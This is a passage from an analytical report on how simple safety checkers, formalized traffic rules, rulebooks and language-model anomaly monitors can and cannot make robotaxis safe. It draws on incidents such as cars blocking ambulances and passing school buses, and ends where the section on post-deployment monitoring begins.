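Developers have an incentive to make their cars yield less readily to other drivers. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars in San Francisco more assertive, for example when changing lanes, because overly passive cars disrupted traffic.

One way to program this is to decide how much weight the car gives to other people's interests. Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation. A driver's satisfaction with an outcome is

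$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi,$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the benefits to the driver and to the other person. At $\varphi = 0$ the driver is purely selfish, and at 45° both people count equally. Suppose that letting another car merge costs the driver one second and saves the other car four. The selfish driver refuses, and anybody above 14° lets the car in. When Schwarting and colleagues estimated this angle for each driver in recordings of merges and left turns, their predictions of how the drivers would move became 25% more accurate.

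A model that predicts which drivers are likely to yield makes assertive driving safer. A developer may also be tempted to use it to have the car push in front of whoever seems most polite. Distance rules don't prevent this as long as the other driver brakes in time.

### Illegal, hazardous or only rude

These behaviors need different remedies, because some break the law, some are lawful but can hurt people, and some merely annoy them.

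| Behavior | Legal status | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | Illegal | Low in most cases, but a child may die |
| Rolling through an empty four-way stop | Illegal | Low if the car has detected everybody |
| Braking hard for no reason | Often legal | Rear-end crash |
| Creeping at people in a crosswalk | May breach the duty of care | Falls, or a step back into traffic |
| Ignoring a wave at a junction | Legal | Little beyond delay |
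| Refusing to let a car merge | Usually legal | Little, until the other lane ends |

Developers have little room for judgment in the first two rows, even where the violation might give better results on average over many trips. Decisions about the next two rows need evidence from the road, such as how often following drivers have to brake sharply behind the car. Developers who respond to complaints about timid cars should check that changes for the last two rows do not increase incidents in the first four. For example, Waymo's cars behaved around buses in a way that was meant to keep them out of the way, and this behavior led to a recall.

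The category in the last row can also change quickly. A robotaxi that holds its place in a freeway lane while a lorry alongside signals to merge is only breaking a custom. But if the lorry's lane ends in 100 m, its driver has less than four seconds at 60 mph to find another gap, brake hard or leave the road.

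## Adding traffic rules and scene understanding to the checker

A distance check permits most of the behavior described in the previous sections, so researchers have tried to extend the checker. Some write traffic law as formulas that a computer can evaluate. Others rank the rules so that a car can break a minor one to follow a more important one, or use language models to detect scenes that no rule covers.

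### Traffic law in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must be true over time. A formula can require that a car has stood still for three seconds or will leave a junction within five. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used it to write down German motorway law. They explain that traffic rules are usually vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records the scene around it, so it can work with exact rules.

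One formalization of traffic rules is based on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Each rule was first rewritten in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. The rules were then expressed as formulas that combine predicates, which are statements about the scene that are either true or false, such as "the car is in the leftmost lane".

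A follow-up paper, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), covers junctions. In it, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite German accident figures for 2019 that support checking more than following distance. Drivers who kept too little distance caused 16.1% of car accidents, while mistakes over priority caused 17.6%. Their rule for stop signs, with the predicates in plain words, is

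$$G\big(\text{crosses line} \land \text{at stop sign} \land \lnot\,\text{lights working} \;\Rightarrow\; O\,G_{[0,3]}(\text{line just ahead} \land \text{stationary})\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G$ | at every moment from now on |
| $G_{[0,3]}$ | throughout the next three seconds |
| $O$ | at some earlier moment |
| $\land$, $\lnot$, $\Rightarrow$ | and, not, if–then |

Before crossing the line at a stop sign, the car must be stationary for three seconds within 1 m of the line. It counts as stationary at speeds up to 0.1 m/s. Tesla's rolling stops, at up to 2.5 m/s, would break this rule even at an empty junction.

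The two papers contain 14 rules, nine for motorways and five for junctions, and the Munich group publishes more online.

### How often recorded drivers broke the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the nine motorway rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. They did not test the ninth, which protects vehicles joining from a slip road, because the recordings contained no slip roads.

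| Motorway rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | 62.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not hold up traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
| Do not pass faster traffic lanes on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in a jam | 100% |
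| All eight rules | 36.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds, even though the distance rule was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking, so two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needed only 11 m between them, compared with 83 m using the example values from the RSS formula. But a car at 35 m/s approaching one at 25 m/s still needs 42 m under this rule, so many of the violations may come from drivers closing in before they overtake.

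The three scores of 100% show very little, because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or sat in a jam. An if–then formula counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a rule scores 100% when the situation it covers never occurs.

The junction rules produced similar results. At two recorded junctions, almost all drivers gave way correctly, and about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. Maierhofer and colleagues consider 90% low, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so couldn't break the rule. The drivers who broke it rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In separate tests, about 18% of simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, but this figure doesn't describe human drivers.

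A car that obeyed these formulas exactly would therefore drive differently from most of the people around it. The Munich researchers argue that this need not slow traffic, because automated cars react faster. That is plausible for following distances, but faster reactions do not help with a three-second halt at an empty stop sign, which may surprise the driver behind.

### From recordings to a moving car

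Some traffic rules depend on what happens next. The slip-road rule forbids a car to move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road is going to join the motorway, and the junction rules depend on conditions such as whether two vehicles will occupy the same area within a second. A program that evaluates a recording can check the later frames, but a moving car has to predict what other drivers will do.

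RSS avoids this difficulty because, as Hasuo points out, its conditions use only current values. A live check of traffic law cannot rely on current values alone for any rule about what someone will do next.

The junction paper also assumes a clear view of the junction and leaves out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and rail vehicles. These limits are reasonable for a research paper, but many of the incidents described earlier fell outside them. In May 2026, for example, cross traffic hid an officer from a Waymo taxi, which then did not follow the officer's signal and crashed.

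In slow motorway traffic, German drivers must leave a path clear for emergency vehicles before any appear. The formalized rule applies when at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at 30 km/h or less and the road is at least 7 m wide. Vehicles in the leftmost lane must then keep to the left edge of that lane, and all others must keep to the right edge of their own lanes. On a road exactly 7 m wide, two cars of 1.8 m that each stay 10 cm from the edge leave 3.2 m between them, enough for a fire engine.

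A simple checker could enforce the rule that drivers must make room for emergency vehicles in motorway jams, because the check needs only positions, speeds and a map. The car doesn't have to hear a siren, since the rule applies even when no emergency vehicle is coming. However, the rule doesn't cover city streets, where the blockages in San Francisco and Austin happened.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that nobody had yet published a comprehensive set of formalized traffic rules. Writing them has since become easier. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites work that uses language models to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, which gives a person a draft to correct. But faster translation does not help the car determine whether a rule's predicates are true on the road.

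### Rulebooks

Some rules conflict, and a checker that treats every rule as absolute may leave the car with no permitted action. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed resolving such conflicts with a rulebook, which is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The score can be the seconds spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies for a rule against harming people.

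Let $r(x)$ be the amount by which outcome $x$ violates rule $r$, and let $r' > r$ mean that $r'$ has the higher priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Outcome $x$ may therefore be worse on some rules, as long as for each of them it is better on a more important rule. If the developers have ranked all the rules in a single order, the car compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and moves down the list until the outcomes differ.

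In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car cannot stop in time for an obstacle in its lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car swerves across the line.

The example changes if there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that swerving would also cause a collision. The researchers simulated this with a car at 9.5 m/s and two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and lowered the impact speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. Censi and colleagues write that this ranking fully captures the concept of RSS. It also led to a higher impact speed, which is a reason for regulators,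 rather than a company's lawyers, to decide the ranking.

### Crossing a solid line for an ambulance

The same method applies to making way for an emergency vehicle. In this example with invented numbers, a taxi is waiting behind a delivery van on a street with a solid centre line. An ambulance comes up behind the taxi, and a cyclist is approaching in the other lane. The taxi has four options.

| Option | Energy transferred to people | Ambulance held up for | Distance driven across the line |
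|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 40 s | 0 m |
| Cross at once | 1,000 J | 4 s | 30 m |
| Let the cyclist pass, cross, then pull in | 0 | 9 s | 30 m |
| Let the cyclist pass, cross, and stay across the line to the next junction | 0 | 8 s | 300 m |

The developers rank harm to people highest, then delay to the ambulance, then crossing the solid line. The harm rule eliminates crossing at once, because it would injure the cyclist. The ambulance rule eliminates waiting. If the developers had ranked the solid line above the ambulance, the taxi would have waited 40 seconds. Without the last row, the rulebook would select the sensible maneuver, passing the van and pulling in.

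With the last row, it selects 300 m on the wrong side of the road to save the ambulance one second. A strict ranking never accepts a slightly worse result on a higher rule in exchange for a much better result on a lower one. Censi and colleagues propose giving two rules equal rank and adding their violations with weights. If one second of ambulance delay counts as much as 20 m across the line, pulling in scores 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, staying across the line scores 8 + 15 = 23, and waiting scores 40. The car then pulls in, but somebody has to justify equating 20 m with one second.

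The top rule causes a similar problem. Every option carries some small risk of hurting somebody, so if the car compares exact estimates of harm, they will almost always differ and the ambulance will almost never affect the choice. Developers can round the estimates so that tiny differences count as ties. The size of the rounding step then determines how much extra danger to a cyclist the car accepts to help a patient.

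Waymo's trouble with school buses was also a ranking error, since its software put the courtesy of clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus. A written rulebook would have let a reviewer see that order. But Censi and colleagues show that adding a missing rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing preferences only if it ranks last. A duty to ambulances has to rank higher, so adding it can change the car's decisions in situations that the company has already tested.

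nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area. The company estimated that all of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. According to Censi and colleagues, only human safety has an undisputed place at the top, and public debate and regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

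A rulebook ranks outcomes that other software has predicted. In the example, the numbers 40, 9 and 8 were assumed. A real taxi's software has to work out that the ambulance is trying to pass, how long the van will stay and whether the ambulance could squeeze by.

### Language models that watch for odd scenes

Teslas have reacted to traffic lights carried on a truck, a case no list of rules would have included, and have braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such scenes semantic anomalies in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. The software correctly identifies each familiar object, but the combination misleads the car. To detect these anomalies, they proposed a monitor based on a large language model, which has learned from text what trucks and billboards usually carry.

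The monitor examined the camera image twice a second. An object detector turned the image into short phrases describing each object and its surroundings. A language model, text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything in these phrases could make the car behave unsafely.

The researchers tested this on 69 scenes built in the driving simulator CARLA. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs or traffic lights. The others contained a stop sign on a billboard or poster (16), a truck carrying a traffic light (18), or something strange in the next lane, such as a boat or an elephant (15). They compared it with two standard methods. SCOD estimates how unsure the object detector is, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the image looks.

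| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms per image without an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with object detector | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

At ordinary traffic lights, the language model raised a false alarm on 46% of images. Most errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that did not exist. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the false alarm rate fell to 8%.

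The 92% overstates the monitor's performance, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of images would also detect 92% of anomalies if each stayed in view for ten images, or five seconds. The language model did better than chance, though. The Mahalanobis method had nearly the same false alarm rate under the same scoring and detected only 48%.

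The language model monitor flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes in ordinary scenes, compared with 80% for SCOD. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using the methods together. A language model that reads a description of the scene cannot notice a person the description leaves out, so the monitor would probably not have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi.

The driving tests also used a simple, hand-written planner, whose mistakes are easy to anticipate, whereas driverless taxis rely heavily on learned software. A second experiment used a learned program to control a robot arm that put blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that the researchers had chosen to confuse the program and 16% of the harmless ones. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, often for no clear reason, so the alarms were a weak guide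 to its failures.

### False alarms, delay and the choice of fallback

At two images a second, a car examines 7,200 images an hour. Even the 8% rate would produce 576 false alarms an hour, though many would come in runs from the same scene. To limit each car to one false alarm an hour, the monitor could falsely flag only 0.014% of images. Even then, with one remote assistant for every 43 cars, as Waymo had in early 2026, each assistant would get a false alarm about every 84 seconds.

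Later models are much stronger than the one in this test, and many take images directly, so they don't need the separate object detector that caused most of the errors. They probably do better, but the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 500 from the 8% that the 2023 model achieved with perfect descriptions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several newer models on real driving scenes, but its results are qualitative, so they do not show how much the rate has fallen.

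Delay adds to the distance at which the car has to see the problem. If the car examines an image every $T_s$ seconds and the model needs $T_m$ seconds to answer, the car must see the anomaly from

$$d = v\,(T_s + T_m) + d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $d_{\text{stop}}$ its stopping distance. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the example RSS values give a stopping distance of 35 m. With half a second between images and an assumed two seconds for the answer, the car needs 68 m, nearly twice as much. In a city street, a parked lorry or a bend often hides the road at that distance.

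*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) reduces this problem with two models. When a fast detector flags an anomaly, the car keeps both its normal plan and a recovery plan feasible while a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters. The car carries out the recovery plan only if the slower model selects it. In one simulated drive, the slower model classified the anomaly as harmless, and the car returned to normal operation.

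The slow model only examines scenes that the fast detector flags as abnormal, and the detector may fail to flag a flooded road or an ambulance behind the car. Safety also depends on the recovery plan. In the 2023 simulations, the anomalies made the cars stop in the middle of junctions or on a freeway, and a monitor that responds by stopping the car there would cause the same harm.

Engineers can build better fallbacks, such as stopping on the shoulder. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, modelled a doer and checker for reaching a chosen stopping place there, assuming that the surrounding cars hold their speed. Someone still has to choose a place where the car won't block a fire engine.

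### "Do not obstruct an emergency vehicle" as a formula

The duty that robotaxis kept breaking in San Francisco and Austin fits on one line. Let $c$ be the car and $e$ an emergency vehicle:

$$G\big(\text{responding}(e) \land \text{on route}(c,e) \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,t_1]}\,G_{[0,t_2]}\,\lnot\,\text{obstructs}(c,e)\big).$$

$F_{[0,t_1]}$ means "at some moment within the next $t_1$ seconds". Whenever an emergency vehicle is on an urgent run and the car is on its route, the car must be out of the way within $t_1$ seconds and stay out for $t_2$ seconds. Without the $t_2$ requirement, a car could comply by moving aside for an instant and then blocking the emergency vehicle again.

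The formula is about as long as the one for stop signs, but its predicates are much harder to evaluate. For a stop sign, a computer can decide whether a car is stationary within 1 m of the line by checking its speed and comparing its position with a map.

| Predicate | What the car can measure | What it has to recognise or judge |
|---|---|---|
| responding | Flashing lights, siren | Whether this is an emergency vehicle and whether its crew is on an urgent run |
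| on route | Both positions, the street map | Where the crew is going and which way they will take |
| obstructs | Free width beside the car | Whether the crew could get past or use another way |

Recognising an emergency vehicle takes a learned classifier, and the vehicle's lights alone do not show whether it is on its way to a call. A fire engine parked at a crash has its lights on, while one about to leave its station may not have switched them on yet. In May and June 2023, driverless cars blocked fire engines inside their stations, so a checker that waited for a siren in the street might have reacted too late.

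Only the crew and the dispatcher know a fire engine's route, and the crew may change it. A driverless car could avoid guessing by treating every street the engine might reach as part of the route. But at 30 mph, an engine covers 400 m in 30 seconds, and if it passes four junctions on the way and can take three directions at each, it has 81 possible paths. Every driverless car on any of them would have to clear the way, many times a day in a big city. Treating all these streets as the route would also not have kept a space free for the ladder truck at the burning building.

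**Obstructs.** The natural definition compares two situations, one with the car and one without it:

$$\text{obstructs}(c,e) \iff T_{\text{with } c} - T_{\text{without } c} > \delta.$$

Here $T$ is the time the crew needs to arrive and $\delta$ is the longest delay that counts as harmless. To calculate $T$, the checker has to predict what an ambulance driver would do if the car were not there, including whether the driver would mount the kerb or reverse and take another road.

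The definition also fails when several cars block the same street. In Austin on March 1, 2026, four or five Waymo cars stood in a line in an ambulance corridor. Removing any one of them would have left the others in the way, so the difference is zero for each car and none counts as obstructing the ambulance. Developers could compare the street with and without the whole group, but then the checker in each car has to decide which vehicles belong to the group.

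The simpler check for a 3 m passage beside the car avoids these predictions but, as explained earlier, fails on narrow streets.

If the software judges each of the three predicates correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the checker works from at least one wrong input in about 14% of encounters. The program that evaluates the formula may be small enough to meet ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety grade, but the complete check is no more reliable than the learned software that supplies its inputs.

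The distance rule also depends on other software to find objects, but engineers can verify a distance with independent instruments such as lidar and radar. No sensor measures where a fire crew intends to go, so an independent check would have to come from another learned model or a person. On January 12, 2026, a remote agent gave Waymo's software the wrong answer to a simpler question, whether a school bus had its signals on.

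Emergency services could supply part of the missing information by transmitting which vehicles are responding and their planned routes. A car could then look up the first two predicates instead of inferring them. The transmission would have to reach cars during a power cut or network failure, when many of them may be stopped in the road. Whether a particular car is in the way would still depend on the width of the street, the vehicles around it and what the ambulance driver is willing to try.

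## Whether a simple checker can cover every hazard

The duty not to obstruct an ambulance is easier to state than to apply. The table compares twelve incidents on this point. In one of them, a Cruise taxi drove into the back of an articulated bus in 2023. According to Koopman and Widen, the software had detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front one.

| Incident | What a distance checker lacked | Would stopping have helped? | Missing rule | What the car has to perceive |
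|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | A position for the woman under the car | Yes, by staying stopped | After touching a possible person, do not move until you have located everybody nearby | Contact, and where each recently tracked person is |
| Cruise taxi hits an articulated bus, 2023 | The back half of the bus | Yes | None, since the distance rule covers it | The whole bus |
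| Cruise taxi collides with a fire truck, 2023 | The truck's priority over a green light | Yes, short of the truck's path | Give way to a vehicle with its siren on | The siren and the truck's position |
| Tesla cars roll through stop signs, until 2022 | The legal duty to stop | Yes | Stop fully at every stop sign | The sign and the line |
| Waymo car passes a school bus, January 2026 | The ban on passing | Yes | Stay stopped while the bus's signals are on | The bus, its lights and its stop arm |
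| Waymo car sets off against an officer's signal, May 2026 | The officer's order | Yes | Stay stopped until the officer signals you to go | The officer, the gesture and whom it is for |
| Waymo car drives past an arrest, 2025 | The danger from drawn guns | Only before the scene | Keep out of active police scenes | Officers, weapons and the extent of the scene |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes, 2026 | The closure | Only before the closed lane | Keep out of closed lanes | Cones, signs and patrol cars, and what they close |
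| Waymo car drives into floodwater, April 2026 | The depth of the water | Only before the water | Do not enter water of unknown depth | Water and its depth |
| Waymo car stops on rail tracks, January 2026 | The tracks | No | Keep off rail tracks unless there is room to leave them | The tracks and the free space beyond |
| Apollo Go taxis stop on ring roads, March 2026 | The danger of the stopping place | No | Do not stop in a fast lane if you can reach a safer place | The type of road, the shoulder and the traffic behind |
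| Waymo car blocks an ambulance, March 2026 | The ambulance's need to pass | No | Leave a responding ambulance room to pass | Which vehicle is responding, and its route |

Each of the eleven missing rules fits in one sentence, but those sentences leave out exceptions, and some of the rules conflict. If a taxi has touched somebody on a rail track, one rule forbids it to move and another forbids it to stay. Engineers therefore have to check each new rule against the existing ones. The eleven rules form 55 pairs, and the roughly 200 that nuTonomy estimated for Massachusetts or Singapore would form about 19,900.

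As the last column shows, a small program can enforce the rules that depend only on a map, the car's own speed or a contact sensor. Most of the others need a learned model or a person to interpret a gesture, a scene or an intention.

### Rare hazards and test miles

Whether more driving would reveal the hazards that the eleven rules miss depends on how many kinds there are and how often each occurs. Suppose the rules miss 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each of them once per billion miles on average. Together they cause one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. In ten million test miles, the car has about 100 such events, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers fix all of these hazards perfectly, about 9,900 kinds remain, and the rate of dangerous events falls by only about 1%.

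If each kind occurs at rate $r$ per mile, the share of kinds that a fleet has not met after $M$ miles is $e^{-rM}$. The next table shows the results for the example if every fix works.

| Miles driven | Kinds found | Miles between events after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 101,000 |
| 271 million | 24% | 131,000 |
| 693 million | 50% | 200,000 |
| 2.3 billion | 90% | 1 million |

The second row is roughly the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A large fleet makes progress against rare hazards, but only after its cars encounter them on public roads.

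Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two cars that both average one million miles between unsafe surprises. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. That much testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail because many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

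The two cars differ in how often their surprises repeat, which miles between events does not measure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Each of Koopman's cars would have about 1,000 surprises during the test. Almost every surprise for the first car would repeat a known kind, while about 990 of the second car's would each be the only one of its kind. A company could publish this share without revealing how its software works.

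Real hazards probably include both common and rare kinds, which makes early progress misleading. If the example also included ten common kinds, each occurring once per million miles, the total rate would double to two events per 100,000 miles. After ten million miles, engineers would have seen each common kind about ten times, and fixing them would halve the rate. The next ten million miles would lower it by only about 1%, because the remaining kinds are rare.

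Waymo's record suggests that some common kinds of hazard are still not handled. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026, and passed stopped school buses dozens of times. Because these failures were repeated, they can't be excused as part of the heavy tail of rare hazards.

The number of hazard types also depends on how developers define them. If every unusual object in the road is a separate type, there are countless types, but a single distance rule covers every object the sensors detect. Similarly, a rule to keep out of closed lanes covers closures marked by cones, tape or weaving patrol cars. Broad rules shorten the list, but the car still has to recognise each of the many forms a closure can take.

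In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman uses an ordinary stop sign to show how hard it is to cover every hazard. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker holds the same sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. The car has to tell whether the pole is fixed in the ground, but the base may be hidden. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything too rare in the training data, however common it is on the road.

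More training data may not fix such a case. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 on a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He suspects that systems trained in one piece, from sensor input to driving output, are hard to correct, but calls this speculation.

The abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposed that a vehicle should detect when something unexpected happens and remain safe without understanding it, which would remove the need for a complete list of hazards. Koopman and Widen warn that learned software may not notice what it has never been trained to detect. If the training pictures contain too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognise a road worker in yellow as a person, and nothing would trigger an alarm.

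### An action that is always safe

Even a perfect surprise detector needs a safe action to fall back on. RSS relies on braking, but no single action is safe in all twelve incidents. Stopping would have helped in six, and in three more only if the car had stopped before entering the dangerous place. In the remaining three, the stopped car was the hazard.

Developers can add another fallback, as Cruise did with its pullover, but the software then has to choose between staying and moving. A checker that always prefers the same one would be wrong either for the taxi with a woman underneath it or for a car on rail tracks. To choose correctly, the checker needs to know whether somebody is under the car and whether a train may come, and if it has to detect these things itself, it can no longer be simple.

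A checker can sometimes avoid the choice by acting earlier, as with the rule that a car may enter a rail crossing only when there is room beyond it. The general version of that rule would require a safe stopping place within reach at every point of the route. On a one-kilometre bridge without a shoulder, a car at 55 mph has no such place for about 40 seconds. If its sensors fail halfway across, it can only stop in the lane or drive on with damaged sensors. The company has to exclude the bridge or accept that risk.

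In Koopman's view, the industry has already chosen people as its fallback. He thinks robotaxis are not viable for general use without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits. For people to serve as a safeguard, he sets four conditions:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
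- The company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often cannot catch them.

The incidents include failures of each condition. Cruise's taxi moved off without waiting for help, San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed the remote staff, and a remote agent gave the wrong answer about a school bus's signals. Koopman goes too far when he writes that every incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions, since Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because engineers had programmed them to. His first condition also brings back the problem of detecting surprises, because a car that doesn't recognize that a lane is closed will drive into it without asking for help.

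### What the learned driver still has to guarantee

In Koopman's 2018 slides, the checker is "entirely responsible for safety", which is why the learned driver can have a low integrity level. A simple checker with reliable sensors can ensure a safe following distance on its own, but it can't ensure that the car lets an ambulance pass. The learned driver must therefore meet that requirement itself, and its developer needs evidence that it does, as strong as if there were no checker.

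A checker that stops every hazard of one kind is still limited by the hazards it misses. Suppose 90% of the learned driver's dangerous plans would lead to a collision with a detected object, and the checker stops all of them. The other 10% still get through, so the car is ten times safer than it would be without the checker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted cars a thousand times safer than human drivers. In this example, the learned driver would have to provide the rest of that improvement.

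Adding a second learned system as a checker helps much less if the two systems' failures share a cause. Suppose each misses an emergency vehicle once in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in a million. But if half of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as a dirty camera or the same gap in the training data, both miss it about once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

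ISO 26262 can also leave these requirements out, because it covers only malfunctions. A taxi that stops in front of an ambulance because it was designed to stop when uncertain has not malfunctioned in that sense, so no integrity level applies to the blockage. ISO 21448 covers such behavior, but it has no graded levels that a developer could split between two components. A company could therefore truthfully state that an ASIL D checker backs up every ASIL D requirement, even though none of those requirements covers blocking ambulances.

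Koopman and Widen also see a problem with using controllability, one of the three factors that determine the levels, for vehicles without a driver. For a frequent situation that could kill somebody, the standard assigns level B if almost any driver could avert the harm, and level D if the situation is difficult or impossible to control. A driver may easily handle a sudden loss of power on a hill by braking, but an empty taxi has nobody to press the pedal. A developer who reuses a controllability rating that assumed a driver therefore gives the component too low a level.

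These arguments leave a developer three legitimate options when a simple checker cannot meet a requirement. The developer can show directly that the learned driver meets it, exclude the roads or weather where the situation arises, or give the decision to a person and show that the person is reliable and available in time. Waymo used the second option when it took its driverless cars off freeways.

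### The envelope as one layer among several

Advocates of envelopes can accept that envelopes miss some hazards, because they claim only to prevent collisions. Koopman and colleagues describe RSS as a "formally provable aspect of safety". They concede that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations, such as when the road becomes icy while the car is already braking hard. They argue that the method can protect people even if engineers have not fully validated the learned components.

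Envelopes help with the heavy tail of rare hazards because a car can keep its distance from an object without recognising it. A mattress on the road and an escaped horse therefore need no separate rules. Koopman and colleagues also see their small operating regions as a way to handle gaps in the developers' catalogue of scenes. If the car cannot tell which region it is in, it can adopt the more cautious limits.

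Collision-avoidance envelopes leave other hazards to other layers, and whoever builds those layers has to decide which layer takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a taxi stands half a metre behind a delivery van when an ambulance arrives behind it. With its example values, the RSS formula requires 0.66 m between standing vehicles, so RSS forbids the taxi to start forward, even at walking pace to steer round the van. A layer that handles emergency vehicles would tell the taxi to make that manoeuvre. If the envelope always takes priority, the ambulance has to wait, but if the other layer can override it, the no-collision guarantee depends on that layer too.

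### Safety as meeting constraints

Koopman and Widen respond to the gap by changing what counts as safe. The next table compares their proposal with ISO 26262.

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Free of unreasonable risk | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
| Harm or loss | Physical injury or damage to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment, animals or society |
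| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to those affected |

A safety constraint is a limit that affected people or institutions place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Having a lower average risk than human drivers can be one constraint, but meeting it cannot make up for breaking another. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians. A constraint on harm to pedestrians would rule the technology out even though total deaths fell.

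Constraints can be easier to check than risks. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. The car would not have to predict the truck's route. Another of their examples would keep robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck. A company can apply that rule from its control centre, and doing so might have shortened the line of Waymo cars in Austin's ambulance corridor.

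The simpler rule would make many cars pull over for a truck that was never going to pass them. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that overly cautious behavior reduces mobility and makes the vehicles less useful. They add that nobody can foresee every scenario on open roads, so developers can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it.

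Nolte and colleagues also doubt that the new definitions are necessary. General standards already define risk broadly, in one case as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an engineer can count violations of people's values, such as legality or mobility, as harm. In their view, adding the term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. Koopman and Widen anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies that want to comply cheaply will read a definition as narrowly as they can, so a standard should state the broader meaning outright. Because ISO 26262 can leave out hazards such as blocking an ambulance, their worry seems justified, whichever wording is better.

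Neither definition specifies how a car should recognise an ambulance. Some of the constraints also concern patterns that no single car can detect. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that it is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, which may explain the cluster. An on-board checker cannot prevent such a pattern, though a company can examine it in its records.

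### Monitoring after deployment

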